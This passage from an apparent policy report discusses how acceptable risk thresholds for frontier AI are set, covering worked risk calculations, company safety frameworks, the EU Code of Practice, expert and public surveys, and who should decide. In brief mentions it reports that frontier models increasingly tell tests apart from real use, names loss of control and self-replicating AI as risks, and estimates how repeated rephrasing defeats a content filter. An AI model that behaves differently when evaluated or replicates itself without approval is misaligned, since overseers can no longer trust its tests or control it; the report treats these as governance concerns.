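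### A worked example

Suppose a government decides that no AI model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a terrorist attack that kills thousands of people. Analysts estimate that five groups attempt such an attack each year without AI, and that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 5 in 10,000. If a model raised each group's chance of success by 20%, the total would rise to 6 in 10,000, an increase equal to the limit.

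*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the second step into two tasks. Analysts first map how a hazard leads to harm, for example with fault trees and event trees, and then estimate how likely each path is and how severe the harm would be. In this example, they would also have to ask whether the model would lead more people to try. A sixth group with the original chance of success would by itself bring the yearly risk up to the limit. If the model raised both the number of attempts and the chance of success by 10%, the yearly risk would rise by 21%, just over the limit.

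For the third step, experts would have to judge what a model must be able to do to raise the chance of success by 20%. They might decide that it must answer a set of unpublished questions as well as a specialist could. Testers would then ask the model those questions.

The capability threshold depends heavily on the estimate of the risk without AI. If the analysts' estimate were ten times too high, a model would have to raise the groups' chance of success by 200% to reach the limit. If it were ten times too low, 2% would be enough. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that a limit on added risk should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage. As they point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

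The tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Users may later connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A developer should therefore set the capability threshold somewhat below the calculated danger level.

### Arguments for and against starting from risk

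The main argument for starting from a risk threshold is that people care about harm. A developer that starts from a capability, such as scoring 60% on a set of hacking exercises, can't explain why it didn't choose 40% or 80%, whereas a risk threshold gives a reason for the choice. It also lets a developer compare different dangers. If a model is close to its limit for cyber-attacks and far below its limit for biological weapons, the next million dollars should probably go to preventing cyber-attacks. Because a risk threshold doesn't prescribe a method, a developer can meet it by training a weaker model, adding safeguards or restricting who may use the model.

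The main argument against basing release decisions directly on estimates of AI risk is that the estimates are unreliable, as the gap between human and simulated experts in SaferAI's ransomware study showed. A developer could reverse its decision by consulting a different panel.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators treat their safety goals in much the same way. If estimates of AI risk become more reliable, risk thresholds should arguably influence decisions more directly.

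A capability threshold can hide errors in the risk estimate it is derived from. If the estimate is ten times too low, the threshold will be wrong too, and it will look more reliable than it is. But the developer at least makes the uncertain estimate before it knows how its new model will score, which makes it harder to adjust the estimate to suit the result.

### Compute thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines

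Governments and companies use several kinds of threshold for AI, and they differ mainly in what someone has to measure:

| Threshold | What someone measures | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computation used in training | The developer knows it before training starts | A small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | Testers can check it | It leaves out how many people would misuse the model |
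| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | It deals with the harm itself | Nobody can estimate it reliably |
| Red line | Whether the model has a forbidden ability or does a forbidden thing | Everyone can understand it | It allows no exceptions, even for a model with good safeguards |
| Paired risk and control indicators | What the model can do and how well the safeguards work | It shows how much protection each model needs | It requires a model of the risk that connects the two |

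The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it places extra duties on the model's developer. This compute threshold works as a first filter because it spares small companies from expensive tests, but it is a poor basis for a final decision because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

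Capability thresholds are the most common kind in companies' own policies. Some are fairly exact. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's threshold for speeding up AI research if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. But a capability is only a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the threat from potential attackers. In the worked example, the same model would be twice as dangerous if ten groups were planning attacks instead of five.

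A red line is simpler because nobody has to weigh anything. In March 2024, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement in Beijing proposing several red lines. One would forbid AI systems to replicate or upgrade themselves unless people had expressly approved the step and helped with it. Red lines suit abilities that no known safeguard could make safe, and countries can negotiate them more easily than a probability. But people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed one. A model that writes most of its successor's code while engineers approve each change is arguably improving itself with human approval, but that approval may mean little if the engineers no longer understand the code.

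### Pairing the danger with the safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) combines a test of the model with a test of its safeguards. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually by the model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The developer first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, and then sets a rule that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain level. If they can't, the developer has to stop until they can.

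Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of the exercises, the developer must protect it at the third of five security levels to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

A developer that has fixed any two of the three quantities can work out the third. Suppose the limit on added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a model without safeguards would add 1 in 1,000. The safeguards must then prevent at least 90% of the harm. If the next model would add 1 in 100 without safeguards, they must prevent 99%. A developer whose safeguards can prevent only 95% may not release any model that would add more than 1 in 500 without them. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually limited by their safeguards in this way, because few exist for the most serious risks, so a developer's main choice is how capable a model to build.

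The control indicator has to measure the share of attackers whom the safeguards stop. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests may not be enough for the second model, because someone who can rephrase a request 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt were independent. The share of attackers stopped also depends on whether the company notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

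Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals using AI more. They want most of this work done before the main training run, partly because a developer with a release date to meet will be tempted to loosen a threshold. They concede that connecting a test score to a yearly probability remains difficult, and their proposal to use panels of experts for this would have all the problems of expert elicitation. Still, with even a rough pairing, a company knows to prepare stronger security before it trains a more capable model, which it would not know from a capability threshold alone.

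### Risk tiers and a longer list of harms

A single threshold divides models into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes several categories based on expected harm, with safeguards and responses set in advance for each. To use invented figures, a model expected to cause less than $10 million of damage a year might need only routine monitoring. One expected to cause up to $1 billion might be available only to customers whose identity the company has checked, and the company could not release a model expected to cause more than that. The advantage of tiers is that safeguards can increase in steps as models improve.

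Expected harm doesn't distinguish one large disaster from many small accidents, so a regulator would need a separate limit on societal risk. This also applies to the "risk budget" that *CENTRY* (2026) proposes, which limits how much expected harm each component of an AI system may contribute.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of harms in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies had promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds in eight areas. Four of these, including weapons and cyber-attacks, appear in many company policies. The other four are deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They advise aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", since better data may come too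 late.

The companies have mostly preferred a shorter list. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members' policies typically focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. Treating these risks separately makes sense because a company can correct a discriminatory hiring tool after complaints but can't undo an epidemic. But this doesn't justify leaving discrimination without any limit. Discrimination happens often enough to measure directly, so a regulator could limit the harm itself without needing a capability threshold.

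### What current trials can detect

In the worked example, somebody must determine whether a model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20%. The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which people are randomly assigned to attempt a harmless substitute for the dangerous task with or without AI.

Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the people with AI and 7% of those without it completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers combined results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced people's chances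 by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

An increase of 20% is well inside that interval, so this trial alone cannot show whether the models were above or below the limit in the example. It is also hard to estimate a model's effect on a whole attack from its effect on one task. A crude calculation shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. If an attack required five tasks and a model helped equally with each, an improvement of only 3.7% per task would raise the overall chance of success by 20%. Applying the ends of the trial's interval to all five tasks would give anything from a 78% fall to a 120-fold increase.

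A larger trial would help, though not enough. The table gives the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement, using the usual 5% test of significance:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | about 770 |
| 5% | 6% | about 16,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | about 8.6 million |

The last row uses the rate from the worked example, so no trial could test that limit directly. Researchers can only study easier steps, where more people succeed, and rely on a risk model to connect those steps to an attack.

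Trials of this size can still detect large effects. If the 2025 models had made people ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task, Hong and colleagues would almost certainly have seen it. A developer could therefore use such a trial to show that a model stays below a lenient threshold, but not a strict one. The result applies only to the models in the trial, so a developer would have to repeat the work for later ones.

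If the limit is strict, neither a developer nor a regulator could prove its case from current trials, so the decision again depends on who has the burden of proof.

### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

The limit in the example applies to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the British research organisation GovAI, calls this approach sensible in general. Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure than total risk. Blaming a chatbot for information that anyone can find in a library would make little sense. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies the same reasoning to models whose weights are public, since a model that only does what cheap tools already do adds little danger. It also reports that most evaluations still don't compare models with such baselines systematically.

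A few risks have no baseline. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts can estimate how many cyber-attacks would happen without language models, but a baseline does not apply in the same way to losing control of an AI system. The marginal risk of losing control is the total risk.

For other dangers, the result depends on the baseline. GovAI lists several possible baselines, including human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date such as 2023, and the company's previous model. Some companies also compare their models with those of competitors.

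Suppose a rule lets each new model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, compared with the model before it. If each model adds 0.9 in 10,000, every one complies, but after ten models the yearly chance has nearly tripled, from 5 in 10,000 to 14 in 10,000. If the rule had instead compared each model with the world before AI, the second model would have failed, because the first two together add 1.8 in 10,000.

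Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers don't consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI models, so readers often can't tell what a claim of low marginal risk means.

Judging a model's risk by comparison with competitors' models creates a further problem, because if one company lowers its standards, the others may follow. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that Anthropic's policy at the time let the company consider weaker safeguards if a rival had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind added a provision for comparing risk with competitors to the third version of its policy,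 and Meta's thresholds apply only if a model would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting the models competitors are expected to release would be even worse, because every company could then be reckless on the expectation that the others would be too.

The companies have a reasonable defence. If a dangerous model is already free to download, a company that restricts its own equivalent loses customers and protects hardly anyone. This argument is convincing when the rival's model is permanently public, but weaker when the rival could still improve its safeguards or withdraw the model, because a second unprotected model would then make the harm harder to reverse.

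A regulator could require two comparisons. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would show how far AI as a whole had raised the risk. A current baseline would show how much difference one company's decision makes. The regulator could limit the total increase in risk from the whole industry and use the second comparison to decide which company has to act.

For models with public weights, the result of either comparison can change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that people can weaken a model's protections by training it further, and proposes that developers decide in advance what should trigger a repeat of the comparison.

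### The EU Code of Practice

The EU requires some companies to decide what risk they consider acceptable. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer has to explain how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For the four main dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), it must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do, and it may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any its model has reached, so that the developer has planned for the next level before the model reaches it.

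The developer must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for a company policy that draws mainly on the code. The template has sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and on when the company expects to reach higher tiers.

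The code comes close to the procedure Koessler and colleagues recommend, but it leaves out the first step. A company has to justify its tiers, yet neither the AI Act nor the code sets a limit on expected deaths or on the chance of a catastrophe. Two companies could therefore both follow the code while one accepted 100 times as much risk as the other. This is understandable for a first set of rules, since the EU could hardly enforce a limit on something nobody can measure. But companies are still deciding how much risk other people should bear.

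### How companies state their risk tolerance

In December 2025 SaferAI published an assessment of twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, the policies that set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored each one against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

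All twelve scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. These three did best:

| Company | Harm it wants to prevent | Probability it would accept | Score for defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | None given | 22% |
| OpenAI | Death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None given | 16% |
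| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from certain attacks | None given | 13% |

These descriptions of harm are not risk thresholds because they don't include a probability. OpenAI could accept a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of thousands of deaths without contradicting its policy. Google DeepMind was vaguer, referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. No company described how it had chosen its tolerance. Most companies were vague about capabilities, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of attempts to get round them.

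There are reasons to be careful with the scores. They measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI's researchers had proposed the standard that the criteria are based on, and SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, while SaferAI gave the two almost equal scores. But the finding that no company states an acceptable probability doesn't depend on how the criteria were weighted, and anyone can check it by reading the policies.

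Some thresholds became less precise when companies revised them. The second version of Google DeepMind's policy mentioned doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, while the third referred only to "substantially accelerating" it. xAI's draft policy of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests, and the final policy in August omitted those limits. The scores also predate the third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, which dropped the company's promise to pause development unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long published explanation with the unexplained changes at other companies.

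A 2025 California statute, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, and a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own. A company that promised to keep the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 would risk a fine if its estimates came out higher, but a violation would be much harder to prove if it had promised only to keep risk "acceptable". The statute therefore gives companies a reason to avoid numerical limits unless someone else sets them.

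## Deciding who sets the threshold

Before choosing someone other than AI developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, it helps to separate that question from how large the risk is. In November 2024, an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, discussed thresholds for advanced AI. Some of the experts distinguished the level of risk, which researchers can investigate, from risk tolerance, which is a question of values (OECD, 2025). For example, a virologist may know better than anyone how likely a laboratory leak is, but that gives her no special authority to decide how much danger the neighbours should have to accept.

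### Seven candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge of the risk | Answers to | Speed | Gains from a lax limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The most about their own models | Owners and customers | Hours to days | Yes, directly |
| Courts | Whatever the two sides prove | Higher courts | Years, and only after a dispute | No |
| Legislatures | Little, except through advisers and hearings | Voters | Months to years | Sometimes, through donations and local jobs |
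| Expert agencies | A good deal, if they can hire specialists and inspect companies | Legislature, government and courts | Months to years | Sometimes, if they also promote the industry |
| Independent verifiers | A good deal, if companies let them in | Whoever licenses or pays them | Weeks to months | Yes, if developers choose and pay them |
| International bodies | Whatever member countries share | Member governments | Years | Some members do |
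| The exposed public | Little about the technology, but the most about what people will tolerate | Nobody | Months, for an organised panel | Some people do, as users or shareholders |

Developers know the most and can act the fastest, but they also gain the most from a lax limit. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that makers of food and medicines are not allowed to be the only judges of whether their products are safe. They want independent bodies to help set AI thresholds as well as test models against them. They also doubt that industry associations count as independent, since the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

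Legislatures have the best claim to decide questions of value, because voters can remove their members, but they often leave these decisions to agencies. In the *Benzene* case, Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the workplace limit for a reason no other justice adopted. He argued that Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to choose between workers' health and the industry's money, since an instruction to protect workers "to the extent feasible" gave the agency almost no guidance. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has required only that Congress provide an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power, and it hardly ever strikes down a statute for lacking one.

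Rehnquist was right that somebody accountable should make the choice, whether or not the Constitution requires it. A statute that told an AI agency to prevent "unacceptable risk" would leave the agency to decide how much risk is acceptable. Congress could write a number into the statute instead, but the ban on cancer-causing colour additives shows how hard a statutory limit is to adjust. As a compromise, an agency could propose a limit and explain what it would cost, and Congress could vote on it. The agency could then choose and update the tests without another vote.

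### What experts said in 2024

The largest survey on this question is by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 experts, from the OECD's AI network and from leading research institutions, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Their average scores on who should set thresholds were:

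| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents probably distrusted companies mainly because of their conflict of interest. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process scored 1.54, the second-highest in the survey, and the statement that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold scored 1.44.

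The experts agreed much less about how to justify a particular risk threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Chauncey Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour scored −0.02. Respondents outside the private sector mildly supported deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (averaging 0.70), while those in the private sector averaged −0.08. Companies may doubt the risk estimates, or may not want to commit to a level of harm.

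Participants supported consulting academics (1.43) much more strongly than consulting the general public (0.66), and some worried that the public lacks technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ask the public how likely an accident is, but a weaker reason to exclude the public from deciding how much risk to accept.

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. Every question was optional, and only 126 to 128 people answered the ones about who should set thresholds. Participants may have understood the terms differently, and the questions about how to set thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. An average near zero could mean that everyone was neutral or that half the experts were in favour and half against. The survey also didn't specify the difficult details of the popular option, a panel, such as who would choose its members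 and what would happen if they disagreed.

### What the public wants

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

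People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred regulation by governments to self-regulation by companies, and international to national regulation, but these gaps were about a quarter as large. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government control, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, while Americans were undecided between national and international rules.

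Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current approaches often differ from what citizens want, above all in the United States. The general direction of the safety finding is convincing because it was the same in all seven countries, although the gap in China was small enough to be due to chance. But the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, and respondents did not have to give up anything specific for more safety.

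Neither survey asked people how much risk from AI they would accept. A useful question would ask what they would give up to lower that risk, such as whether they would wait a year longer for new medical treatments if the delay cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Even then, the answers might not produce a reliable number. In an American study from the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people respond similarly to numbers that differ by a factor of 100, a quick survey can't establish whether they want a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

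### Three ways to involve the public

In an agency consultation, officials publish a draft and invite comments. The NRC developed its nuclear safety goals this way. It held two workshops in 1981, published a draft for comment in 1982, revised it in 1983 and tried it out before adopting the final version in 1986, so critics could object before the numbers were final. But consultations mainly attract people with a professional interest. The OECD ran one on AI thresholds alongside the expert survey and opened it to anyone online. Schuett and colleagues report that 45 people took part, at least three of whom had also answered the survey.

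A citizens' assembly avoids this problem by recruiting a cross-section of ordinary people, who hear from experts and then make recommendations. In 2016 South Australia used one, which it called a citizens' jury, to consider storing other countries' nuclear waste. A royal commission had found that the business could be very profitable. More than 300 people met over three weekends, and about two thirds opposed the idea under any circumstances. Many did not trust the government to manage the project or believe the financial forecasts. The government abandoned the plan the following year.

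A deliberative poll surveys the same people before and after they study a question. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, and 471 people completed it. Support for finishing them rose from 37% to about 60%, and opposition rose from 28% to about 41%, as undecided people made up their minds. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned to cancel the reactors, but he accepted the result. A majority of the same group also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power.

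Both groups dealt competently with a technical subject, and their opposite conclusions suggest that the format does not determine the answer. However, they decided on particular projects rather than choosing a probability. An AI assembly would probably do better choosing between complete options, such as releasing models sooner under a looser limit or later under a stricter one. Whoever wrote those options and chose the expert witnesses would have considerable influence, so people on different sides of the debate should share that job.

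### Who decides today

Four agreements between 2024 and 2026 deal with the limits of AI development, and none of them sets an acceptable level of risk:

| Agreement | Who backed it | What it leaves to companies | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 AI companies | Choosing the thresholds | Nobody directly |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The US president and six companies | Designing the controls and choosing the auditor | Possibly the Federal Trade Commission |
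| Paris call, November 2026 | Six countries, ten AI companies and some civil-society groups | Most decisions, until the signatories agree on common standards | Nobody so far |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | AI companies and others who met at King Charles's invitation | Putting the principles into practice | Nobody |

In Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks. Mobile World Live's *AI leaders commit to safe AI development* (2024) reports that they would take feedback on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company could comply by hearing that feedback and then choosing its own limit. The promise has some legal force only where a statute, such as California's SB 53, requires companies to follow what they publish.

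Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in the White House accord. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company committed to having "robust internal controls", a team to carry them out, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that broke its promises might face a lawsuit.

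The FTC's record on privacy shows that this route can work, but slowly. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and it obtained an order against the company. In 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating that order. The FTC could more easily catch an AI company that had no auditor than one with weak controls, because nobody has defined what makes controls "robust".

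The Paris call followed a video conference that French President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with companies including Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries did not sign the call.

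The companies that signed agreed to independent evaluations, early warnings about serious incidents, and ways of shutting models down. They go further than the accord in one respect, since they also intend to develop common technical standards and publish non-sensitive test results. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

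The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland in September. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Most are general, such as the principle that AI should serve people and the environment. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a passage saying that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The passage does not specify how to divide that responsibility or what counts as foreseeable. OpenAI and California are now disputing both points.

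Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that, according to the principles, absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement. The companies that helped draft the principles have therefore accepted that these limits are not theirs alone to set, but they have not said what they will do until governments agree. Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but said recent cyberattacks showed that companies could not go on deciding by themselves what happens.

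### The executives' plans

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI developers, Demis Hassabis (then running Google DeepMind), Sam Altman (OpenAI) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic), each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds much agreement among the plans. All three want independent testers to examine the most capable models before release. They also want a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify companies that meet them and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous.

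People disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block the release of a model. This would give the final decision to officials who do not profit from the model, but it also raises Dean Ball's worry about concentrated power.

The plans are worth considering even though the people who proposed them run AI companies. A cautious developer loses customers to a less cautious rival, and a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. But established companies can also afford tests that a small competitor can't, and they have the best access to officials who are writing standards. A single body would need members from outside the industry and rules against hiring staff straight from the companies it certifies. Its founders would also have to tell it how much risk to accept, because an agency that can block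 models needs a basis for deciding which ones to block.

### Licensed private verifiers

A government could set the limit on risk and leave the testing to private firms. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let companies exceed the limit.

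A 2025 California bill, SB 813, took up part of this idea. As first drafted, it let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits for injury. Certification would have been voluntary, unlike in Clark and Hadfield's plan. The bill also relied heavily on the private bodies to decide what level of risk was acceptable, which is the decision there is least reason to delegate.

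Private verifiers can pay higher salaries than a government agency and can specialise, but they may want to please their customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a study of 473 factories. For some, chosen at random, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution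 standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

This result counts against letting companies choose their auditors without government licensing, which the White House accord allows. The temptation to give a favourable opinion is probably greater for AI auditors than for auditors who measure smoke, because AI models are harder to test and the auditors' judgments are harder to check. The Cato Institute approves of the accord's approach because it avoids the usual drawbacks of licensing schemes, but the experts in the 2024 survey preferred licensed verifiers. Having accredited third parties check thresholds scored 1.28, while a statement that would also allow unaccredited auditors scored 0.46.

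### Open-ended executive power

Moving the decision from companies to officials creates a different danger if the officials' power has no clear limits. The Cato Institute objects that the White House accord spells out the companies' duties but not the government's powers. The accord does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or whether the government could effectively ban a model, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic. In Cato's view, this gives the executive wide freedom to punish companies with little justification.

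The objection concerns more than the companies' profits. A government that can shut down a model without giving reasons can threaten developers that refuse to help with surveillance or whose chatbots criticise the government. A shutdown would also take a source of information away from millions of users without anyone having to show that the model was dangerous.

Officials may still need to act before they can prove their case, since a court hearing could take longer than an attack. American federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order in an emergency without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI statute could similarly let officials suspend a model for two weeks if they publish the threshold they believe it has crossed, and require them to convince a judge before extending the suspension. A published threshold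 therefore protects developers and users from the government, in addition to protecting the public.

Cato also points out that companies outside the accord may have to follow it even though they had no part in writing it. Courts could come to treat its four commitments as the industry's normal standard of care. That standard might be sensible for a company training a frontier model, but a ten-person start-up could hardly maintain an independent board committee and a separate safety team.

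### Countries without a say

Most of the people a global AI catastrophe would kill live outside the countries that could prevent it. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would remove a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing everyone. It would avert 8,000 expected deaths worldwide, about 340 of them in the United States. If each life is worth $10 million, the benefit is $80 billion for the world but only $3.4 billion for Americans. An American agency that counted only its own citizens would reject the safeguard, even though the worldwide benefit is eight times the cost. Even a well-informed and democratic regulator could set the limit too loosely for everyone else.

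International law has mainly dealt with risks that one country imposes on another through compensation. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada had no say in the launch. A 1972 treaty makes the launching country liable for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, about half of what Canada had claimed. A similar treaty would work for an AI cyberattack on a foreign hospital, but not for a disaster that left nobody to claim or pay compensation.

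On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Kenya, South Africa, Australia and Germany, called for mandatory testing of frontier models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and bring governments together when a model crosses a defined capability threshold. The statement is not binding and defines no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

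Technical influence is also concentrated in a few countries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the ten members of an international network that develops methods for testing advanced AI. Kenya is the only African member, and none are from Latin America. In the expert survey, 61% of participants who gave a location were in the United States, Britain or France. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to advance international standards. Doing so would bring in Brazil, India and South Africa, among others, but still leave out most countries.

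Nuclear history suggests that countries agree more easily to warn each other of accidents than to share a limit on risk. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments had adopted a treaty requiring countries to notify each other of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Forty years later, each country still sets its own limit on how likely a reactor accident may be. The early-warning promises in the Paris call are therefore a more realistic start than a common risk threshold. But a warning helps only if a country can prepare. For a risk that no country can prepare for, the countries that host the developers would have to let others influence the limit. They could begin without a treaty, by counting foreign deaths in their own risk calculations.

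## Proving compliance and revising the threshold

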